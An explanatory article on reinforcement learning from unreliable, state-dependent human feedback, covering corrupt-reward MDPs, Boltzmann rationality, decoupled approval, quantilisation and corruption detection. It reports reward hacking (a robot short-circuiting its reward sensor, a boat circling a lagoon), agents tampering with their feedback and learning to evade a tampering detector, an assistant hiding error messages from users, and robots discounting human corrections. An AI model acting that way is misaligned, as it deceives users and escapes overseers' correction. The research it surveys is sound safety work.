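# Learning agents that treat human feedback as unreliable in some states

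## What does it mean for human feedback to be unreliable in some states?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that chooses actions, improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so people supply it, or give feedback from which the agent can infer it. People make mistakes, and their mistakes tend to cluster in certain situations, such as when the light is poor or when they know little about the question. An agent that can estimate where its teachers go wrong can learn more from them than one that treats all their feedback as correct, but the same estimate can lead it to dismiss a correction that was right.

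The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the standard definition. An MDP has a set of states (whatever about the situation matters for the next decision), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts against immediate reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

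V(s) = expected value of [ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. Suppose the arm belongs to a household robot and the person is its owner. The state includes the positions and speeds of the joints, and the actions are the torques on them. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as how upright the mug stays and how close it travels to the table. Only the owner knows the weights, so the robot has to learn the reward function by estimating them from what the owner does.

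The true reward is what the designers want maximised (here, the owner's actual preferences). The robot receives an observed reward, which may be wrong. A "corrupt reward MDP" is an MDP in which the two can differ, depending on the state.

### What the owner can do

Feedback is any signal from a person that the agent learns from. For example, the owner might give the robot a reward by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a trip. The robot has to interpret even this seemingly simple signal. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares several interpretations. A thumbs-up could mean that the action was right in that state, that it was better than what the robot usually does, or it could be a quantity for the robot to maximise. If it means "better than usual", the owner should give less praise as the robot improves. A robot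 built to maximise praise would then mistake a contented owner's silence for a drop in quality.

The owner might instead watch two trips and pick the better one. This is a comparison between two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Developers tune chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies mainly on comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two answers.

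The owner might also push the arm down towards the table mid-trip. This is a correction, which tells the agent that what it is doing or about to do is wrong, and often gives a better alternative. A correction that forbids one particular action ("not over the laptop") is a veto. Finally, the owner can hit the stop button or take the mug away, which is an interruption. The robot can infer from it that stopping was better than carrying on, but not what was wrong with carrying on.

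These signals look very different, and for some years researchers had a separate method for each. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) put them in one form by treating each as a choice among options, some of which the person never sees listed. For example, an owner who presses the stop button instead of doing nothing chooses a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is for the rest of the time over the one it was going to follow. The robot can learn from this choice with the same mathematics as from any other comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this formalism for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and "off".

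### Three kinds of error

Sometimes the owner means to press thumbs-up and hits thumbs-down. Such slips are random noise, equally likely on every trip and independent of each other. Taking the majority of repeated ratings corrects for this noise. If each rating is wrong with probability 0.1, the majority of nine independent ratings of the same trip is wrong less than one time in a thousand.

Systematic bias is different because the errors all point the same way. A common cause is that the person cannot see what the robot sees. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an experiment in which evaluators watched video of a robot hand and sometimes believed it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. More evaluators watching the same video would presumably have made the same mistake.

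*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives a software example in which an assistant installs drivers and can hide the error messages. When the assistant hides them, the user thinks the installation probably went well and prefers that run to one with a visible error. An agent trained on such comparisons learns to hide errors.

Bias can also come from the rater's condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that sustained stress shifts what paid annotators prefer, but they have not measured the effect. Their statistical point holds even if that hypothesis is wrong. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors centred on the true preference, but it does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if the raters never influence each other.

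Other errors depend on the state. Suppose a robot's owner is away and rates its work through cameras, but the kitchen camera has frozen on an image of yesterday's clean counter. Her ratings are accurate in every other room, but in the kitchen they don't depend on what the robot did.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) formally defines this kind of unreliability for comparisons. N(τ₁, τ₂) is the probability that a person reverses the correct label on a pair of trajectories. The noise is uniform if N is constant and feature-dependent if N varies with features of the pair. For example, errors may be more likely when two trajectories are nearly alike or when the one object that distinguishes them is barely visible. Feature-dependent errors are harder to filter out because they form a pattern that a learner can mistake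 for a preference. The reliability of feedback on language models also varies with the state, which in this case is the prompt. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), raters typically disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

Feedback errors depend on the state when they are more common in some states than in others, and such errors can be noise or bias. In a dim hallway, the owner may make random mistakes more often, and more ratings will help, but they won't help if the owner is rating the kitchen through a frozen camera. An overall error rate doesn't show where the errors occur or whether more ratings would help. If a tenth of the ratings concern the kitchen, half of those are wrong, and all the other ratings are correct, the overall error rate is 5 per cent. A robot that assumes a 5 per cent error rate everywhere trusts the kitchen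 ratings far too much and the others slightly too little.

Labels that contradict a task's programmed reward also may not be noise. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60 and 55 per cent of the labels in two datasets of human preferences about a simulated robot hand contradict the programmed reward, and it classes these as label noise. But random labels would contradict the reward about half the time, so a rate of 60 per cent suggests that people were judging by something else. It could be something they misperceived or something the programmed reward leaves out, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

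### The Boltzmann model of human choice

To learn from fallible people an agent needs some account of how their choices relate to their preferences. The standard one is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its value). For two options A and B with values v_A and v_B:

P(A) = exp(β·v_A) / ( exp(β·v_A) + exp(β·v_B) )

Here β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they pick the better option more reliably. (Some papers define β the opposite way, so that a larger value means a more random human.) Under this model people err mostly when the options are close in value, roughly as one would expect of a careful but imperfect judge.

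Suppose the robot considers two possibilities equally likely: the owner values a low path one unit more than a high one, or the reverse. It offers both paths and she picks the low one. With β = 3, an owner who prefers the low path picks it 95 per cent of the time, and an owner who prefers the high path picks the low one 5 per cent of the time. Her choice therefore favours the first possibility by about 20 to 1, and the robot's confidence in it rises from 50 to 95 per cent. With β = 0.5, the two figures are 62 and 38 per cent, so the same choice favours the first possibility by about 1.6 to 1, and the robot's confidence rises only to 62 per cent.

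In this example each choice multiplies the odds by exp(β), so it takes six choices at β = 0.5 to move the robot as far as one choice at β = 3. Lowering β is thus a way of discounting feedback, that is, of giving it less weight as evidence because it seems unreliable. (The factor γ, which discounts future reward, is a separate matter.)

Overestimating β is dangerous. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when the person makes a mistake, the likelihood the agent assigns to the true reward falls exponentially as its assumed β rises. The paper recommends a lower value as the cautious choice. But when feedback is rare and correct, a low β means that a single correction barely changes the agent's estimate of the reward.

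The agent also cannot infer β from the choices alone, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore notes that estimating β requires a known reward function for calibration.

More fundamentally, β only scales the weight of a choice, so the model can't represent errors that consistently go in one direction. If the owner consistently misjudges the kitchen, a low β means the robot needs more ratings to reach the wrong conclusion, but it still gets there. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various known biases and found that the inferred rewards were much less accurate when the learner assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational than when it modeled the biases correctly. One simulated person headed for a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond their planning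 horizon. The Boltzmann learner concluded that the nearby reward was worth about as much as the distant one, or more.

In practice, developers usually set β to a single constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes uniform reliability. It instead varies β between comparisons, setting it low where a language model judges that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. In robotics, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates β separately for a particular human input and calls the result situational confidence.

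### Learning from a correction and obeying it

When the owner pushes the arm, the robot has to respond right away. It also has to decide what, if anything, to infer from the push about what she wants in general. A designer can make these two decisions separately.

Many robot arms don't learn from being pushed. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for robots that people touch, the arm gives way like a spring while someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path when they let go. Losey and colleagues object that the person then has to push again on every trip, even though the first push was good evidence that the plan was wrong.

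*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), which discusses when a machine may refuse a command, gives an example of the reverse case. A blind person at a crossing tells a robot guide dog to go. The pedestrian light is green, but a driver is about to run a red light. The dog should stay put, even though the command is good evidence that its owner wants to cross the road.

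Sometimes an agent should neither obey human feedback nor learn from it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. The car should not hand over control or draw conclusions about how its owner likes to travel. The paper compares this with an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, in which case the car should yield. Jeon and colleagues hold that switching a robot off should stop it now and also teach it to avoid the same disaster later. On that view, the car should also learn to slow down in snow.

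Some designs combine the decision to discount an order with the decision to disobey it. Milli and colleagues study a robot that treats each order as evidence about the human's preferences and then takes the action that is best under its updated estimate of them. If the robot gives an order little weight, its estimate hardly changes and it carries on as before. They prove that, with a correct model of the human, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and does better if the human is not perfectly rational. They also find that a robot whose model omits features the human cares about obeys less than it should.

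### When the owner and the robot disagree

A robot's owner pushes its arm off the path it calculated to be best and onto a lower one. She may have slipped, or not seen that the lower path would catch the tablecloth. Or the robot's estimate of her preferences may be wrong.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) analyses a human and an AI system that share the same goal but observe different things. If the human observes everything relevant that the AI system does, the system can always defer to her without loss. If the system observes everything relevant that she does, it never needs to defer. The hard cases are those in which each observes something relevant that the other does not.

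In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she runs, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. If the assistant always waits for her approval, the expected payoff is 1. The best joint plan gives an expected payoff of 1.75. Under that plan, the assistant runs the older type of code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, but asks before running the newer type, which could crash her computer. The assistant still sometimes runs code that doesn't work on her machine. The calculation also assumes that both sides know the payoffs and probabilities, but a robot that is still learning its owner's preferences doesn't know them.

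How much the robot should trust the push depends heavily on those probabilities. Suppose there are two possible paths, exactly one of them right, and the owner and the robot make errors independently. If the owner is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the robot 1 per cent, then when they disagree, she is the one who is wrong about 92 per cent of the time, and the robot has good reason to discount the push. But if the robot's error rate in this state is 30 per cent, because it has seldom carried anything over a tablecloth, she is wrong in only about 21 per cent of disagreements. The push is the same in both cases, so the robot can't use it to determine which error rate applies.

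## Can an agent work out which rewards are corrupt?

A wrong reward can look exactly like a right one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe this problem mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Another example comes from a real experiment, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

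Both errors are systematic, so averaging repeated rewards doesn't remove them.

A corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, has finitely many states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C that turns the true reward R(s) of a state s into the observed reward R̂(s):

R̂(s) = C_s( R(s) )

In the shower, C_s(r) = 1 for every r. Wherever the sensor works, C_s(r) = r. In the boat race, the true reward might be the boat's finishing position. The true reward in the lagoon is 0, but C makes the observed reward higher. The agent sees its current state and the observed reward but never R or C.

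Several recent models instead treat corruption as random at each step. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), there is a fixed probability at every step that the learner receives a number chosen by an adversary instead of the genuine reward. If that probability is below one half, most of the rewards the learner collects in any one state are genuine, so comparing many visits limits the damage. *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) ties corruption to the stage of training. For the middle 40 per cent of its training, a simulated running robot has a 30 per cent chance at each step of receiving a random number in place of its reward, and it is not told when this phase begins or ends.

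*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers language models that learn from automatic tests of their answers. If a random error reverses the test scores of a whole group of answers with probability p, the expected learning signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p. With p = 0.2, the model still learns in the right direction, at 60 per cent of the strength. The paper claims this only for its own corruption rule, not for faulty tests in general. That limit matters because if p were 1 for some kind of task, the factor would be −1, and the model would learn the opposite of what its designers wanted on those tasks. The shower is closer to that case, since the sensor is always wrong there.

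### Why no agent succeeds in general

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it loses by not knowing which CRMDP it is in. Write G(μ, π) for the total true reward that policy π can expect in environment μ over t steps, and M(μ) for the most that any policy could expect there. Then:

regret of π in μ = M(μ) − G(μ, π)

The worst-case regret of a policy over a class of environments is its regret in whichever member of the class suits it least.

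"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment μ with a mirror image μ⁻ that has the same states, actions and transitions. The mirror image reverses the true reward, and its corruption function undoes the reversal:

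R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)  and  C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

Since the class contains all functions, it contains μ⁻. The observed reward in μ⁻ is C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), as in μ. An agent therefore has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments.

At every step the true rewards in μ and μ⁻ add up to 1, so over t steps:

G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t

It follows that the policy that earns least in μ earns most in μ⁻. If m(μ) is the least that any policy earns in μ, the best policy in μ⁻ earns t − m(μ). Now add the agent's two regrets:

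[ M(μ) − G(μ, π) ] + [ t − m(μ) − G(μ⁻, π) ] = M(μ) − m(μ)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the agent, so for every π the regrets in the two environments add up to M(μ) − m(μ), and at least one of them is at least half that sum. M(μ) − m(μ) is the regret of the worst possible policy in μ, so choosing the μ that maximizes it completes the proof.

For example, suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in μ earns 90 and the worst earns 10. An agent that earns 60 has a regret of 30. In the mirror image, it earns 40 while the best policy earns 90, so its regret is 50. An agent that played μ perfectly would have no regret in μ and a regret of 80 in the mirror image.

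The robot in the shower faces such a pair of possibilities. Either the shower reward is fake and it should bake cakes instead, or the cake reward is fake and the shower reward is genuine. Nothing the robot observes distinguishes the two. People find the first possibility more plausible because they know something about showers and sensors. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since an observed reward carries no information about the true reward if the two can be related in any way. Any method for spotting corrupt rewards therefore has to assume something about corruption that the agent can't confirm from the rewards themselves.

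### Safe states and a limit on corruption

For all their positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers guarantee the observed reward is correct in certain safe states, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory. They call all other states risky, meaning only that nobody has guaranteed the reward there, and assume that at most q of them are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, but the shower and lagoon examples both violate that.

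*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) similarly assumes that an adversary can reverse at most C of the human labels. The learner gets one label for each trajectory and can't ask again. C limits the number of wrong labels, whereas q limits the number of corrupt states, so a single corrupt state can give the robot a million wrong rewards and count only once toward q.

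Knowing q isn't enough, even in an easy environment. Everitt and colleagues assume one where the agent can never get trapped, can stay in any state, and has plenty of good states to choose from (for example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2). They consider two Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for each possible environment and update it as they learn. One maximises expected observed reward. The other treats observed reward purely as evidence and maximises expected true reward. Both can suffer a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states.

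Surprisingly, the agent that aims at true reward fails. Suppose there are six risky states, of which up to two may be corrupt. The agent visits them all and sees the rewards in the first row of numbers.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if no state is corrupt | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if states 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

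If the agent believes state 6 is probably the best, it goes there and stays. If states 1 and 6 are the corrupt ones, it earns 1/6 per step when it could have earned 1, an average regret of 5/6, or about 0.83. With 100 risky states, the average regret would be 0.99.

A more suspicious agent can also do badly. If it distrusts very high rewards and settles in state 4, states 1 and 4 could be corrupt, with true rewards of 1 and 1/6 respectively, so it earns 1/6 when it could have earned 1. If it is suspicious enough to pick state 1, there may be no corruption, in which case it still earns 1/6. The proof requires only that, after the agent has seen all the rewards, its prior beliefs imply that one state is best, which is true of nearly all priors.

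This is arguably a worst case. The agent maximises true reward averaged over its own beliefs, so if those beliefs match the real frequency of corruption, no other agent does better on average. It does badly only when the state it prefers is corrupt, which would rarely happen if corruption were scattered at random. But Everitt and colleagues point out that this was no coincidence in the shower and the lagoon, because the agent was looking for the highest reward and found it where the signal was broken. How much the theorem should worry a designer therefore depends on how good the agent's prior is. A prior on which surprisingly high rewards are probably faults would keep the robot out of the shower, but it would also keep the robot away from good things it had never encountered before.

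### Observing a state's reward from elsewhere

The problem arises because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward observed in the shower is inflated, the robot observes nothing elsewhere that contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s receives a report on the reward of a state s′, often different from s. Some reports may be unavailable from some states. A state is corrupt if any report the agent receives there is false.

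The smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards for states 1 and 2 could be (0, 1) if neither state is corrupt, (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt. The agent can exclude only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt.

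With decoupled feedback, an agent receives reports about the rewards of both states while in either one. Suppose the reports are (0, 1) in both state 1 and state 2. The true rewards must then be (0, 1), because otherwise the reports received in both states would be false, which the agent knows is impossible.

The agent was lucky that the reports agreed. If it had received (0, 1) in state 1 and (1, 1) in state 2, it would have known that one report was corrupt but not which one. A third state with reports on both would have shown which. In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states (at least three when q = 1). With more than 2q reports, the majority is always right because at most q are false.

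If every state meets this condition, the Bayesian agent that aims at true reward has a long-run average regret of zero, but learning the true rewards can take a long time. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has observed every available report. This takes an expected time of at most 4·D·|A|^(2D)·|S|³ steps, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states and D is the travel time between the two states that are furthest apart. For a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A sensible route would be far shorter, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent eventually learns the true rewards.

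Everitt and colleagues then ask which ways of learning from people meet the condition. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a person occasionally gives a careful evaluation of some situation, can meet it if the robot receives those evaluations in the laboratory. Learning values from stories can also meet it, because a robot in almost any situation can hear a story about almost any other.

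Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers what a person wants by watching them act, is a borderline case. A person's action in one state is mainly evidence of how they compare the states they could reach next, so the agent may get evidence about each state from too few others. Everitt and colleagues construct an example with two states in which the agent can let the human influence where they go next. In state 2 the agent's perception is faulty, and it always sees the human choose the action that favours staying, though half the time they end up in state 1 anyway.

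Two explanations predict exactly what the agent sees. The human may want to stay in state 2 and succeed only half the time. Or the human may want to leave, choose the action for leaving, and succeed half the time, while the agent misperceives the choice. The human has no influence over what happens in state 1, so the agent can't learn anything there to decide between the explanations. If the agent considers working sensors more likely than faulty ones, it concludes that the human prefers state 2 and stays there permanently. If the human actually wanted to leave, the agent has mistaken repeated attempts to get it out of state 2 for a wish to remain there.

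### Sensor faults and human misjudgements

The assumption that at most q states are corrupt suits sensor faults. A short circuit in the shower garbles every report the robot receives there, whatever the report is about, but doesn't affect reports it receives in the hall. Everitt and colleagues make this point and warn that other errors, such as irrational behaviour or mistaken evaluations by the human, probably call for different assumptions.

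Human misjudgements often depend on what is being judged rather than on where the robot is. In the earlier example, the owner's kitchen camera has frozen on an image of a clean counter, so she gives the robot the same wrong answer about the kitchen whether it asks from the hall, the bedroom or the laboratory. In the theorem's terms, every state from which the robot can ask her is corrupt, because it receives a false report in each. A single misjudged room therefore makes the number of corrupt states equal to the number of vantage points, and the majority vote is unanimous and wrong. The laboratory isn't safe either, because its guarantee covers the wiring and not the owner's view of the kitchen.

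The same counting argument would work with people in place of states. If more than 2q people report on a state and at most q of them are wrong, the majority is right. But if they all check the kitchen through the same frozen camera, they can all be wrong at once, so the limit of q no longer holds.

### Approval for actions the agent didn't take

In a CRMDP the corruption function is fixed, but an agent may also corrupt feedback by its own actions, for example by pressing a button that raises its score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to this case. The feedback is approval, a number for how good it would be to take a given action in the current state, including all its later consequences. Since approval already covers the future, the agent tries to maximise it at each step and ignores later steps. This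 is called myopic optimisation.

One way to prevent tampering is to have the agent propose each action and wait for a rating before acting. A person would then rate the button press honestly before it could distort anything, but would have to stand by at every step. Under decoupled approval, the agent instead draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that rating.

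Suppose a robot can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. Under the usual method, the robot asks for a rating of the action it has just taken, so working scores 1, pressing scores 10, and it learns to press. Now suppose it chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, and presses the button half the time. The extra 10 is then added to half the ratings of each action. On average, working scores 6 and pressing scores 5, which preserves the true difference of 1 in favour of working.

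The general proof for one of their two algorithms, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, follows the same lines. Let k be the action that the agent asks about, δ its true approval and c the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is:

E[ (δ + c) · ∇log π(k) ] = E[ δ · ∇log π(k) ] + E[c] · E[ ∇log π(k) ]

The second term splits into a product of expected values because c depends on the action taken and k was drawn independently of it. The expected value of ∇log π(k) is zero, so the term vanishes, and on average the agent learns what it would have learnt without corruption.

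Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback the agent receives, so an agent that pushes the blocks changes its own feedback. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
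| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates how good each action is, while policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Much of the improvement came from approval and myopic optimisation alone. Agents with ordinary approval didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from doing so.

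The tampering detector is the closest thing in this experiment to an agent's own model of which feedback is reliable. Uesato and colleagues trained the detector, a neural network, on examples of tampering and of honest behaviour. They penalised the agent when the detector indicated possible tampering and ended the episode when it rated tampering more likely than not. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and tampered without being cut off in 46 per cent of episodes. A detector that is very accurate on past corruption can therefore fail once an agent gains from evading it.

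The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. For example, a robot that gives its owner a talk on the benefits of talks might raise only her rating of talks. They also assume that the approval is accurate before any tampering. In their experiments, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A real owner would have to judge actions the robot never took, which is harder than judging what she can see, and the method doesn't protect against her mistakes.

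*MONA* (2025) keeps myopic optimisation and combines it with approval to stop language-model agents learning multi-step schemes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example in which an agent writes tests and then code. If the agent is never trained on both steps together, it gains nothing from writing tests that its later code will pass easily. The same paper warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval itself.

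### Quantilisation

An agent that can't cross-check its rewards can still limit the damage from corrupt ones without identifying them. Everitt and colleagues adapt Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation. The agent explores until it has seen every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. A quantilising robot would find many ways to get a high reward besides the shower, and would probably pick one of those.

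This works if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Let f be the largest possible fraction of corrupt states, q/|S|. In the easy environments described above, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have a reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most f/(1 − δ), and any other pick earns at least δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least:

δ · ( 1 − f/(1 − δ) )

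A higher threshold means better states but fewer of them, which makes a corrupt pick likelier. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √f, and it guarantees an average regret of at most 1 − (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, that is about 0.06. If one in 25 is corrupt, it is 0.36. In the example with six states, of which two may be corrupt, it is 0.82, hardly better than the 0.83 of the Bayesian agent. (If states 1 and 6 were the corrupt ones, the quantilising agent would pick among states 3 to 6 and have an average regret of 0.46, but the guarantee has to cover less fortunate cases.)

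Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a 5-by-5 grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared three versions of the quantilising agent with ordinary Q-learning and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those that look better. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

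| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, and its observed reward was about 0.92. An even draw among the high-reward tiles would give the quantilising agent 0.60 with two goal tiles and 0.72 with four, and its results were close to both. With one goal tile, an even draw would give 0.45, but two of the agent's three versions fell far short, so they evidently weren't drawing evenly.

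The averages also don't show how much the runs differed. In each run, the agent settles on one tile, so it ends up with either 0.9 or nothing. With four goal tiles, the agent settled permanently on the corrupt tile in roughly one run in five.

Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one that looks slightly better. An agent that occasionally takes a random action will nearly always land in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. The quantilising agent chooses randomly among states rather than actions, so it has an even chance of landing in the good one.

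In most tasks, an agent can't stay in one good state forever. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses at random among policies that get their reward from different states, but it must first estimate the value of every policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. They speculate that it would have helped in the boat race. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so an agent willing to accept that lower score could have chosen from a large range of winning policies.

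In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) instead restrain the agent through its beliefs. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their Bayesian agent also considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids untried schemes because they offer little gain and might bring −L. When the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward is no worse than that of its best mentor. The agent doesn't need to know whether an untried source of reward is corrupt, but its safety depends on the mentor being safe.

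### Corruption that stands out from its neighbours

An agent might also recognise a corrupt reward by how badly it fits the rewards nearby. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, show when this works without decoupled feedback. The designer supplies a distance between any two states, and the method rests on three assumptions:

- At least one state is not corrupt.
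- The true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.
- Every corrupt state breaks this limit more, when compared with the non-corrupt states, than any non-corrupt state does when compared with all states.

They suggest measuring how much a state breaks the limit by either counting the states it conflicts with or adding up the sizes of those conflicts. The algorithm ranks all states by the chosen measure and works down from the worst. It marks each state as corrupt if that state conflicts with any state not yet marked, and stops at the first one that doesn't.

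Suppose five rooms lie in a row, one unit apart, with true rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The third room contains the shower, and the robot observes 1, 2, 9, 4 and 5. The 9 conflicts with all four other rooms. For example, it differs from the second room's 2 by 7, although the two rooms are only one unit apart. Each of the other rooms conflicts only with the third. The algorithm marks the third room first, which leaves no conflicts, so it stops.

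The agent can then estimate the missing reward from the neighbours. The second room has a reward of 2 and is one unit away, so the third room's reward is at most 3. The fourth room has a reward of 4 and is also one unit away, so the third room's reward is at least 3, and therefore exactly 3. Usually the limits leave a range, and the agent trains on the lower end of it. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this leads to a truly optimal policy as long as at least one optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states.

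They tested the method on two 5-by-5 grids where the true reward rose from 6 to 10 towards a goal and a few corrupt tiles showed 11 instead of 6. A standard agent went to a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48 per episode out of a possible 64. An agent using the algorithm earned 64 on both grids, although on one, every optimal route crossed corrupt tiles, so the proof didn't apply. It needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that could see the true rewards (57,000 against 31,410 on one grid, 94,380 against 45,310 on the other). They also suggest, but did not test, using the upper and lower limits to decide which state to ask a supervisor about when each question is expensive.

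The two grids suit the method by design. Human errors may not be spiky, because someone who misjudges one situation will probably misjudge similar ones in the same way. Suppose the owner watches the last three of the five rooms through a frozen camera and rates them all at 9. The robot observes 1, 2, 9, 9 and 9. Each of the first two rooms conflicts with three others, while each of the last three conflicts with only two. The algorithm therefore marks the first two rooms as corrupt and stops, which discards the only correct ratings.

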